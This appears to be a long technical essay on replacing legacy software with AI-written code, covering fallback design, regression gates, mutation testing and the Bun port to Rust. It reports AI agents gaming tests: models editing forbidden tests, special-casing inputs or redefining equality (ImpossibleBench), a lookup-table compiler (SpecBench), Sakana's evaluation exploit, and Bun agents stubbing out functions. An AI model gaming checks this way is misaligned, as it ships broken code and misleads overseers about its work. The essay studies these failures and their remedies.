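A vehicle travelling at 100 miles an hour and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 125 metres to stop, so the switch to the old system must happen at least that far from a wall. If the switch is triggered only by a visible violation, it will always happen too late.

Aviation engineers call this method *runtime assurance*. A monitor watches an unverified controller, or a human pilot, and a trusted backup takes over in time to prevent an accident. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn in May 2016. His aircraft fell from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before an automatic system, Auto GCAS, rolled it level and pulled up. More recent designs intervene gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of one that blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre as the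 aircraft nears a limit. Over five flights, it kept a modified F-16 within its limits in all 14 scenarios, including those where the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The sample is small, but the pilot's attempts made the test harder than ordinary flying.

Auto GCAS's requirements put doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot ahead of preventing collisions. One pilot predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore made it wait until an alert pilot would already have acted, with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A system that hands back control as soon as the danger signal clears can switch rapidly back and forth, so Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. A circuit breaker's 30-second wait is also meant to prevent rapid switching.

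The industry standard for drones, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), requires assurance for the monitor, the switch and the backup. It counts a situation as covered only if the monitor can detect the problem and the backup can recover from it. The shop's fallback has gaps in both detection and recovery. If the new function undercharges for deliveries to islands, no check detects the error, although the old function could give the right price. If the shop starts delivering to parcel lockers after it stops updating the old function, the checks will detect when the new function crashes on a locker order, but the old function can't price that order.

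A typical legacy path therefore provides only part of what Simplex needs. Its long record in service, like that of the 747's control laws, is evidence that it is reliable under the conditions it has encountered. But it is seldom simple, because it contains all the repairs that Spolsky warned against throwing away, and it has rarely been verified. It also has no monitor and no rule for when to switch. Sha adds that faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple one. Two functions in the same process don't meet this condition, because if the new one uses up the memory, the old one can't run either.

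*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup does not have to do everything the main controller does. The shop could fall back on a table of ten flat prices by weight instead of the ten-year-old function. It would lose a little money on some parcels, but an engineer could check the whole table in a few minutes.

### What switching back cannot undo

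In business software, automatic fallback is safer before the first action that can't be undone. Before the checkout shows a price, the program can discard it and calculate another. Once the program has charged a card or sent an email, falling back may repeat the action or leave it half done.

Timeouts cause many of these problems, because the caller can't tell whether the work happened. As Rutgers' *Engineering Distributed Systems* explains, a client may retry a request after the server has already carried it out. Suppose the new payment function charges a card, the bank's reply arrives late, and the checkout falls back to the old function, which charges the card again. The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, a unique label for the intended action. The checkout creates the key before the first attempt and passes it to both functions, which send it to the payment service with the charge.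 If the service has already handled that key, it returns the earlier result without charging the card again. If each function makes its own key, this protection fails because the service can't match the second request to the first.

The key also has to refer to the same action each time. *Key insights from Amazon Builder Library* (2021) reports that services at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, store the details of a request with its key and return an error if the same key arrives with different details. If the new code charged €4.90 and the old code then tried to charge €5.90 under the same key, a service with this rule would refuse the second charge. The customer would pay only once, but both versions would have returned an error to the checkout, and the program would have to check with the payment service what happened before telling the customer anything.

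Stored data needs preparation before the switch. If the new system writes only to its own database, the old database is out of date within minutes and a rollback loses orders. *Dual writes*, which put each change into both databases, allow a rollback without this loss, but a crash between the two writes leaves the databases different. A safer method is to save the order and a note that it still needs copying in one database transaction, so that both are stored or neither is. A background job then copies the order to the other database, retrying until it succeeds. Each copy carries an identifier, so a repeat does no harm.

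Changes to a database's structure should add the new form before removing the old one. Suppose the old shipping function reads weights in whole kilograms and the new one needs grams:

1. Add a column for grams and leave the kilogram column alone.
2. Change the program to write both columns.
3. Fill in grams for existing orders.
4. Let the new function read grams, behind its flag.
5. Stop writing kilograms.
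6. Delete the kilogram column.

The shop can return to the old function at any time before it stops writing kilograms. After that, new orders have no weight that the old function can read, and once the kilogram column is removed, every call to the old function fails. The added column can't recover exact weights for existing orders, because the shop may have recorded a 1.6-kilogram parcel as 2 kilograms without storing the original figure.

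A rollback also leaves the new version's mistakes in the data. If each row records which version wrote it, an engineer can at least find the affected orders. Messages are harder to correct. The shop can hold confirmation emails for ten minutes so a quick rollback can stop some of them. After that, it has to send apologies and refunds.

### Amazon's case against fallback

Fallback can make an outage worse even where every action is reversible. The engineer Jacob Gabrielson argues this in AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), which says that Amazon almost never uses fallback. An earlier version he wrote for colleagues, *Modes Considered Harmful* (2006), treats the number of different modes a system can run in as an important measure of its complexity.

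Gabrielson starts with a program on one machine that asks for memory and, when the request fails, uses a second routine to get memory in some other way. This fallback is difficult to test, because a test can fake the failed request but can't easily reproduce the condition of a machine that has run out of memory. The fallback can fail too. It is presumably worse in some respect, such as speed, or the program would use it all the time, so the user now has a slow program on a machine that is short of memory. The fallback may not run for years, and by then its developers will have forgotten how it works. Gabrielson thinks it is better to let most programs on one machine crash.

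The consequences can be much larger when many machines fall back at once. Around 2001, Amazon's website began to show delivery times for every product on a page, sometimes 25 or more. The information came from a supply-chain database that couldn't handle so many queries, so each web server kept a cache, a local store of recent answers. If its cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and every server queried the database, which locked up. The whole website went down because its servers were waiting for replies, and Amazon's fulfilment centres, which used the same database, stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the delivery times.

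Such a design is dangerous even when every line of code is correct. If a cache answers 95% of queries, losing it multiplies the load on the database by 20. A test that disables one cache in a fleet of hundreds would barely increase that load, so it could miss the danger.

Gabrielson recommends improving the main path, or returning an error and letting the caller try again. Another method is to send data before it is needed. For example, AWS gives its virtual machines security credentials that stay valid for many hours, so the machines can keep working if the system that distributes new credentials fails. If a service must have a second path, he advises running both paths continuously, for instance by choosing at random between their answers. He calls this failover because both paths are part of normal operation.

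The argument applies less to a legacy path on the day of the switch than to Amazon's direct queries, because Amazon's database had never handled the full load, while the shop's old function handled every order until the switch. Gabrielson asks why a company wouldn't use the more reliable path all the time. One answer is that it wants to leave the old language or save money, and accepts some risk in exchange. But the old function soon loses its advantages as engineers stop updating it, the data changes, and the people who understood it move to other work, so after a year it is much like the memory routine that nobody has run.

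The shop can lose the capacity to run the old function even sooner. If the new function is five times faster, the shop may cut its servers from 20 to 4. A circuit breaker that then sends the full load back to the old function will overwhelm the remaining servers and cause an outage.

Using the old function regularly answers most of these objections. The shop can leave 5% of orders on it permanently, which shows every day that it still works and provides a comparison group. That share doesn't test capacity, so the team should occasionally send all traffic to the old function at a quiet hour, and keep enough servers for it to handle all traffic at a busy hour. If the shop won't pay for those servers, it can limit fallback to the load the old function can carry and return an error for the rest, so that some customers can still order.

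Keeping the old system ready for fallback costs money, and every carrier rate change has to be made and tested in both systems. The cost is easiest to justify in the first weeks, when the new code fails most often.

### FastCI: fallback at several levels

*FastCI* (Qiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement system with more ways to fall back than most. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tests changes to its model-training software on thousands of GPUs, the specialised processors used for AI. The team receives over 200 changes a week, and a test run took more than four hours on average. The old system chose tests from a hand-written list linking files to tests. FastCI records which functions each test runs and uses that record to choose tests. The paper doesn't say that AI wrote FastCI, so it is evidence about fallback design but not about machine-written code.

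The lowest level of fallback handles missing information. If FastCI has no record of a changed function, it expands its selection to include tests that run related functions. It also shortens some tests, for example by training a smaller model, and occasionally runs both the short and original versions on the same change. If the results differ, it restores the original test. This is a form of differential testing that continues while the system is in use, but it compares only pass or fail, and a fault can go unnoticed between comparisons.

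At the highest level, engineers can go back to the old system through one configuration field, without changing code. One setting sends new changes through the old system instead of FastCI, and the other disables FastCI completely. Some changes, such as those that touch only configuration files, have always used the old rules. ByteDance also introduced FastCI in stages. It first recorded a few tests, then let developers opt in with a keyword in a change's title, then extended the recording to the whole test suite, and finally made FastCI the default.

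With FastCI in production, the average test run became 58.4% shorter, and over three weeks and 784 runs nobody reported a fault that had slipped through because of a skipped test. By the 3/n rule, that is consistent with such faults in up to about 0.4% of runs, counting only faults that someone traced to a skipped test. In a replay of past changes, FastCI ran only 66.2% of the tests that would have executed the changed code. Those tests still covered 99.2% of the changed lines that the full suite would have reached, but the skipped tests could have checked different things about the same lines.

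Fallback also requires enough capacity to run the old system, as FastCI shows. In a two-day trial, FastCI used 63.9% less GPU time than the old system, so switching back would require about 2.8 times as much. ByteDance's GPUs were fully occupied before the change. If the company uses the freed GPU time for other work, the configuration field will still restore the old system in one step, but developers will wait in a long queue.

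### When to delete the legacy path

Deleting the old code turns every caught error into a visible failure. In the earlier example, about 7,000 customers a day would see an error message that fallback had prevented for all but one of them. Engineers should therefore examine the log of fallback calls first. Each entry is a request that the new code couldn't handle, and they should fix those faults until the count stays at or near zero through a full business cycle, including a year-end if the function involves accounts.

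The log doesn't include silent errors, because the checks missed them. To find them, the shop has to keep running both functions on a sample of orders and explain each difference. Before deleting the old function, the shop can save a few hundred thousand orders with that function's results and use them to test later versions. The saved results remain useful until the prices change.

The flag's age is a poor substitute for this evidence. DoorDash's 90-day rule, which Chandratre and Datar describe, is a reasonable way to find candidates, but it doesn't measure how often the new code has fallen back to the old.

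Once the shop has dropped the kilogram column, the old function can't run, and an engineer on duty who switches back to it will make things worse. Switching back also makes things worse if nobody has updated the old function's prices or kept servers for it. In any of these cases, the team should delete it promptly, while the people who compared the two versions still remember why island parcels round up.

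## Experiments on tests as a regression gate

A fault that the regression gate catches before the merge never reaches a customer, so it leaves no wrong charges to refund. The gate also finishes in minutes, while a canary release can take days. How much a company should rely on the gate depends on which faults its tests can detect.

### Baseline, candidate and threshold

A gate compares a *baseline* with a *candidate*, which is the proposed change combined with the latest shared code. It blocks the merge if the difference exceeds a threshold. For the shop's port, the baseline is the old shipping function and the threshold for prices is zero. Speed needs a looser threshold because the same code takes a slightly different time on every run. The shop might alternate between the two versions on one machine, timing each 20 times, and block the change if the new version's median time is more than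 5% higher.

A service can get worse in small steps if each change is compared only with the version before it. If the gate allows a 2% slowdown, 20 changes that each slow a function by 1% will all pass, and the function will end up 22% slower. A team can prevent this by also comparing every candidate with a fixed version, such as last quarter's release.

A *flaky test* sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. If a suite has 2,000 tests and each fails falsely once in 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, so the gate will block about 18% of correct changes. The usual remedy is to rerun a failed test and accept the change if a later attempt passes, but reruns also hide real faults. If a timing bug in new code makes a test fail on one run in ten, the gate catches it 10%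 of the time without reruns and 0.1% of the time with two reruns.

Running the suspicious test 50 times on each version is safer. If it fails about as often on the baseline as on the candidate, the change did not cause the failures, and the team can make the test non-blocking in CI until someone fixes it. If it fails only on the candidate, the new code probably has a fault.

Only the most reliable checks should block a change, as with CloudKitchens' canary checks. A wrong price should block the change, while a 2% slowdown or an awkward variable name can produce a warning on the pull request. However, people are unlikely to read these warnings when agents submit hundreds of changes a day.

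### Where the expected answers come from

Every test needs a source for the right answer, which testers call an *oracle*. For a program with a public interface, the best oracle is often a *conformance suite*, a set of tests that a standards body or the project itself wrote to define correct behaviour. Bun's port, for instance, had to pass the old version's suite. People wrote those tests before the new code existed, so they couldn't have copied its mistakes, but the tests cover only the cases they thought of.

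Old business functions rarely have such a suite. Engineers can instead write *characterisation tests*, which treat the old function's saved results as correct. These tests also record the function's bugs, which is useful in a port because the new code is meant to behave the same way. A differential test runs both versions and compares their results directly, so it needs no saved results and can use any input that both versions accept.

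In *property-based testing*, a programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates hundreds of random inputs to look for one that violates it. The shop's rule might be that a heavier parcel never costs less to ship than a lighter one going to the same address. The method doesn't need an old version to compare against, so it suits a newly discovered algorithm, such as the van-packing rule. But bad code can easily pass, since a function that charges €1 for every parcel satisfies the shop's rule.

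*Fuzzing* feeds a program damaged or strange inputs, keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code and alters them further. On its own, it finds crashes, hangs and memory errors. Combined with a differential test, it also finds inputs that the old and new versions handle differently, such as a postcode with a trailing space that the old function trims and the new one rejects. A *speed budget* sets an absolute time limit, such as 100 milliseconds per price calculation, regardless of how long the old version took.

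### Testing the tests

A team can find out how well its gate catches faults by planting some in the code. *Mutation testing* automates this. A tool makes one small change to the code, called a *mutant*, and runs the tests. If a test fails, it has killed the mutant. If they all pass, the gate would have let that fault through.

Suppose this function prices island parcels:

```
function island_price(weight):
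    kilos = round_up(weight)
    if kilos > 20:  return "refused"
    return 3 + 2 * kilos
```

The shop has two tests. A parcel of 2 kg should cost €7, and the function should refuse one of 25 kg. Together they run every line, so a coverage report shows 100%. Here are five mutants:

| Change to the code | 2 kg | 25 kg | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `round_up` becomes `round_down` | 7 | refused | survives |
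| `> 20` becomes `>= 20` | 7 | refused | survives |
| `2 * kilos` becomes `2 + kilos` | 7 | refused | survives |
| `3 +` becomes `3 -` | −1 | refused | killed |
| `return "refused"` becomes `return 0` | 7 | 0 | killed |

The mutation score is two out of five. The first survivor is the rounding fault from the shop's port, and the third survives only because 2 × 2 and 2 + 2 are equal. Adding a test that a 19.2 kg parcel costs €43 kills all three survivors.

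A score of 100% is often impossible. Changing `> 20` to `>= 21` makes no difference when `kilos` is a whole number, so no test can kill that mutant. Telling such equivalent mutants from real gaps in the tests takes judgement, and running the suite once per mutant takes a lot of computing.

Even well-known projects can have tests that miss many faults in recently changed code. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) mutated functions that recent pull requests had changed in three open-source Python libraries. The existing tests killed 58.6% of the mutants in SciPy (scientific computing), 54.0% in Qiskit (quantum computing) and 16.0% in pandas (data analysis). The researchers chose pull requests whose changed lines the tests did not fully cover, so these figures are lower than the libraries' overall scores would be.

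### When a model writes the tests

The obvious way to fill such gaps is to have a model write more tests. Charoosaei and colleagues studied what happens when the code under test already contains a fault, in an experiment published in October 2026.

The researchers used 145 merged pull requests, 50 each from SciPy and Qiskit and 45 from pandas, and planted 60,780 faults, each in its own copy of the code. They discarded every fault that the project's own tests caught, since a team would not have merged it. They also discarded faults for which a model couldn't write a detecting test within eight attempts, because many of those were equivalent mutants, which don't change the code's behavior.

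Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then wrote a test for each remaining faulty version. It saw the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it and the difference between them, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to produce a test that passed and ran the changed lines. Charoosaei and colleagues ran each finished test on both the faulty and the correct code:

| On the faulty code | On the correct code | Type of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
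|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| passes | fails | fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| passes | passes | weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| fails | fails | invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

These shares are of the 16,416 faults that reached this stage and received a test, not of all 60,780. Across the three projects, 2,482 tests enforced a fault and 626 revealed one. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call crashed, and the model wrote a test requiring the call to crash.

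Much of the imbalance arises because most test generators keep a test only if it passes on the current code. They treat a test that exposes a fault as a bad test and rewrite or delete it. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests in order to count them. An ordinary tool would have discarded all 626 fault-revealing tests. Of the tests it would have kept, between 11% (Qiskit) and 29% (pandas) enforced a fault.

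When someone corrects a fault that a test enforces, the test fails and the gate blocks the correction. An engineer then has to work out whether the code or the test is wrong. Charoosaei and colleagues followed fault-enforcing tests through as many as 49 later pull requests, and 83–91% still enforced their fault at the end. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests later caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

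The exact rates may not carry over to other settings, because the faults were artificial and one small model wrote all the tests. A stronger model might notice that a function crashes for no reason, or it might follow the instruction to produce a passing test even more faithfully. SciPy's 16.9% has a wide 95% interval, from 8.4% to 26.2%, because a few pull requests account for many of the enforcing tests. The direction of the difference between enforcing and revealing tests is much more certain, since their intervals do not overlap in any of the three projects.

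In a port, the gate can require every generated test to pass on both the old and the new function, a check that Charoosaei and colleagues' simulated developer did not have. A test that enforces a translation fault passes on the new function and fails on the old one, so the gate can reject it without anyone reading it. This doesn't help with intended changes, and it stops working when the team deletes the old function. After that, somebody has to check the expected values against a written specification. Tests that expect an error deserve the closest look, as they made up 37–57% of the tests that enforced a fault and at most 9% of those that revealed one.

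### Code that passes and is still wrong

Tests that people wrote also have gaps, which researchers have measured with SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark. Each task consists of a real bug report from an open-source Python project and the tests that accompanied the developers' own fix. A model writes a different fix without seeing the tests. The tests then act as a gate for code they weren't written to check, much as a company's old tests do when an agent replaces its code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that engineers screened for fairness in 2024.

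OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that required some detail of the original fix. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a correct fix that used another name failed.

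The audit mainly shows that tests reject good code, though it is sometimes taken as proof that half the benchmark lets bad code through. OpenAI also chose tasks that its o3 model often failed, which are the ones most likely to be flawed. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the full 500, so at least that share of the benchmark is flawed. A company replacing old code can expect similar false alarms from any test that checks the old program's internal structure instead of its behaviour.

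Evidence that wrong code can pass comes from strengthened tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes adding tests to the benchmark's suites, some for changed code that the existing tests never ran and others aimed at plausible but wrong fixes. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had previously passed, or about 20%. Some of those rejections may be mistakes. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the first version of the new tests depended on particular behaviour of the developers' own fix, and the SWE-ABS team had to revise or remove those tests.

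*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from the web framework Django of wrong code passing tests. The developers' tests checked the text that one function produced, but none ran the link-handling code that later used this text. A fix that neglected the link-handling code therefore passed every test.

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so maintainers' decisions evidently vary. After adjusting for that, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

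That half overstates what a regression gate misses, because some of the rejections were about style. Others were for fixes that did not work or that broke something else, which a gate is supposed to catch. The models had one attempt each and could not respond to comments, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also had the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 bug reports, and the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one report. With only 27 reports, the true rate could be as high as about 16%, so this result does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit.

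FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, tries to turn such reviews into automatic checks. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing criteria that a change must meet before they would merge it. Some criteria block and others only affect the score. One of the blocking checks limits which files a change may touch. Another applies to bug fixes and runs the agent's new tests on the old, broken code, where they have to fail. A test that passes there has not captured the bug. (For a port the rule is reversed, since new tests should pass on the old function.)

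Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, added criteria for what it calls thoroughness. A task may mention a bug in one place when parallel code has the same bug, and a change that fixes only the first is incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at release, 45.5%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. A change scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion and otherwise earns partial credit for quality, so neither figure is the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Cognition also sells one of the models on its list. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside assessment of the previous version, labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

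### What benchmark runs found in a port

Differential tests need outputs that should match, but a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex CLI can produce different outputs on two runs of the same version. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) used a language model to port Codex CLI from Rust to Python at the bank JP Morgan Chase. Their port had 2,621 unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. To compare the whole programs, they gave both versions 80 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and counted how many each completed.

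The original Rust program completed 47.5% of the tasks. The port initially completed none, because Wang and Sengupta had connected the benchmark to a crude substitute for the full program. Correcting this raised the score to 31.3%. They traced much of the remaining gap to requests that the port sent in a format OpenAI's service always rejected. After each rejection, the port fell back to an older interface, which kept it running and hid the fault. The unit tests missed the fault because they never contacted the real service. Correcting the format raised the score to 35.0%.

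The next large gain came from fixing the test setup rather than the translation. Installing the port had changed the Python packages on the test machine, which broke tasks that depended on them. Giving the port its own separate packages and installing a missing search tool raised the score to 45.0%. A complete rerun later gave 42.5%. On 80 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the port solved 59 and the original solved 56.

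Wang and Sengupta call this near-parity, which is plausible but hard to establish with 80 tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the port completed 34 of the 80 tasks and the original completed 38. If the runs are independent, the 95% margin on that difference is about 15 percentage points, so the port could be anywhere from 20 points worse to 10 points better. They also corrected the port until its score on these tasks rose, then reported its score on the same tasks. The faults they found were real, but the final score probably overstates how well the port would do on tasks outside the benchmark.

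### Working until the gate turns green

An agent writes code, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again until everything passes. Agents repeat this procedure thousands of times a day. A pass reached this way is weaker evidence that the code works than a pass on the first attempt, even if the agent does nothing dishonest.

Suppose each attempt is right with probability r, and the gate wrongly passes a share m of the faulty attempts. The chance that a passing attempt is right is

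r / (r + (1 − r)m)

If m is 5%, one wrong attempt in 20 passes the tests. On easy tasks, where half of all attempts are right, 95% of passing changes are right. On hard tasks, where one attempt in a hundred is right, only 17% of passing changes are. If an agent gets equal numbers of both and makes one attempt per task, about 90% of the passes come from easy tasks, and 87% of all passing changes are right. If it retries until every task passes, half the passes come from hard tasks, and only 56% of passing changes are right, even though the tests are the same. These figures assume that the agent retries without using the failure messages. An agent that reads them may reach the right answer sooner, or it may fit its code to the tests, which raises m.

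Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models cheat to pass tests. They altered tests so that no honest solution could pass, for example by changing one expected answer from 2 to 3, and told the models to follow the written task if it conflicted with the tests. Any pass therefore meant that the model had cheated. On altered SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, single-function problems with one wrong value, it passed 2.9% of the time.

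The simplest method was to edit the tests, even though the instructions forbade it. Models also wrote code that checked for the test's exact input, redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, or counted calls and returned a different answer on the second call.

Zhong and colleagues tested 2025 models on deliberate traps, so the cheating rates they measured do not show how often current agents cheat in ordinary work. But OpenAI's audit found that real test suites contain such traps by accident. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) cites benchmarks in which agents gamed the tests mainly on tasks with defective tests, rather than on hard, well-specified tasks. A wrong test in a gate can therefore reject good code and lead an agent to write bad code.

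In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its AI system had written CUDA kernels, routines for Nvidia's chips, that ran 10 to 100 times faster than common versions. Outside users soon found that some were no faster, or even slower. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. A search that rewards speed will find such a flaw if there is one, because kernels that skip the work finish fastest.

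The most informative results for whole programs come from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). Agents built 30 systems, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel, using a written specification and a set of visible tests. Each visible test covered one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features and added no new requirements. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, and a hidden test would do both in a single query.

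Every model scored nearly full marks on the visible tests, so only the hidden tests separated good systems from bad ones. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points in systems under 10,000 lines and 100 points in systems above 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, though size explained only a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

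The worst case was a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the answers in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This version scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search kept the version with the highest visible score, which was the lookup table.

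Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, which is misleading, because they also found that deliberate tricks were rare. Far more often, the agent had built features that worked separately but could not share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, and a monitor looking for cheating would have found nothing. A company replacing a large program is much more likely to get this kind of fault than a deliberate trick such as a lookup table.

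### Remedies

In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks, because they lost useful feedback. A team can avoid most of that loss by hiding only some of the tests. The shop could give its agent 800,000 of the million past orders and hide the other 200,000. Of the 212 island prices that were wrong in the first test run, about 170 would be among the visible orders and 42 among the hidden ones. An agent that memorised the visible answers instead of learning the rounding rule would still get the 42 hidden prices wrong.

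Hidden tests become less useful as the agent learns what they contain, which happens gradually if the gate reports each hidden failure and the agent tries again. Reporting only pass or fail slows this down, and using a new hidden set for the final check prevents it.

Making test files read-only has much smaller drawbacks but is less effective. It worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it can't stop code that recognises a test's input. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists saved outputs, sample data and instructions to skip a test among the things agents have altered. The gate should therefore use its own protected copies of the tests and all of these, whatever the pull request contains.

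Zhong and colleagues also varied the models' instructions. On short problems with contradictory tests, a strict instruction to stop and report flawed tests cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Letting models end the task by requesting human help had a larger effect, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. This remedy suits replacement work, where an agent will often encounter an old test that is wrong.

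Adding more visible tests does not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9. For the C compiler, it grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests on tightly connected code.

Tests written by someone else avoid the circularity that Charoosaei and colleagues found, as long as that person works from the specification and does not look at the new code. Ron and colleagues' experiment showed that a second model is only partly independent. Lu and colleagues have human test writers try to break their own tests, first by writing a deliberately incomplete solution that passes and then by writing a valid but unusual one that fails. They report a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, though this is a company's measurement of its own product. SWE-Bench Pro is also a weak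 baseline. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of its tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

Neither ImpossibleBench nor SpecBench covers differential checks on live inputs, but these checks share the main advantage of hidden tests, and new inputs keep arriving. The lookup-table compiler would have failed on the first new program anyone gave it. In the shop's shadow run, the agent can't fit its code to tomorrow's orders because they don't exist yet. If 10,000 new orders produce no differences, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the rate of disagreement for similar orders. If the agent corrects any differences, the shop should test the corrected version on orders that arrive afterwards.

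## A whole program replaced at once: the Bun port

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser. It also installs packages, runs tests and serves web pages, and it imitates most of Node.js, the older program for the same job. Sumner, who started Bun in 2021, puts its downloads at more than 22 million a month. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and builds its coding tool, Claude Code, on it. It also makes the model that did most of the port, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so it had two reasons to want the port to succeed. Sumner nevertheless published some of the mistakes that got through, with the code.

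Zig, the old language, leaves programmers to free memory themselves, while JavaScript frees it automatically. Combining the two caused a steady run of bugs in Bun. It leaked memory when its code failed to free it, and could crash when the code freed the same memory twice or used it after freeing it. Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes, except in code marked `unsafe`. Sumner had planned to stay with Zig and impose stricter coding rules. He tried the port as a week-long experiment and did not expect it to work.

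### No switch inside the program

Sumner decided against replacing Bun piece by piece. He had concluded from porting a similar tool by hand in 2021 that an incremental port fills the program with temporary code that the team can only hope to delete later. He had the agents copy the old program's structure closely so that the team would still recognise it, and left improvements until after the release.

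This decision ruled out feature flags and automatic fallback within the program, so the port depended on the regression gate. Each copy of Bun contained either the Zig code or the Rust code, so a flag could not send one task to the old code, and a failing Rust function had no Zig version to fall back on. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, counts 710,139 lines of Zig still stored beside the new code at the merge, but they were kept only for reference and Bun's build no longer compiled them. Users could still go back by reinstalling version 1.3.14, the last one in Zig.

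### How the agents worked

Before translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working with the model on a guide to how Bun's usual Zig patterns should look in Rust. Agents then traced every field of every data structure to work out how long its memory had to last, something Rust code often has to state and Zig code does not.

Sumner first tried the method on three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others checked it against the Zig and the guide, and a fourth applied their corrections. When he extended this to all the files, agents sharing one copy of the code began undoing each other's work within about two minutes. He banned the commands that caused this and divided 64 agents among four copies.

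The agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute without compiling them, and later had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors. Some agents, when told to get the code to compile, replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. Sumner then instructed the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The reviewing agents saw a change without its author's reasoning and had instructions to assume it was wrong. One agent caught a bug in new Windows code that compiled and looked plausible. The code handed a pipe to a library that would close it a moment later, but Rust freed the pipe's memory immediately, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. But the same model wrote and reviewed the code, and Ron and colleagues' experiment suggests that copies of a model will tend to miss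 the same things.

Sumner read much of the code himself, though not all of it, with the Zig and Rust side by side, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* uses the time zones recorded in the project's history to attribute 6,667 of the changes to automation and 88 to him. The $165,000 cost, about 31 cents per line of Zig, is an estimate at Anthropic's public prices and covers only the model's work before the merge.

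### What the gate checked

Bun's tests are TypeScript programs that use Bun from outside, so they ran on the Rust version without translation. Sumner gives the totals for three systems:

| System | Test files | Tests | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian Linux | 4,174 | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS | 4,175 | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
| Windows | 4,173 | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

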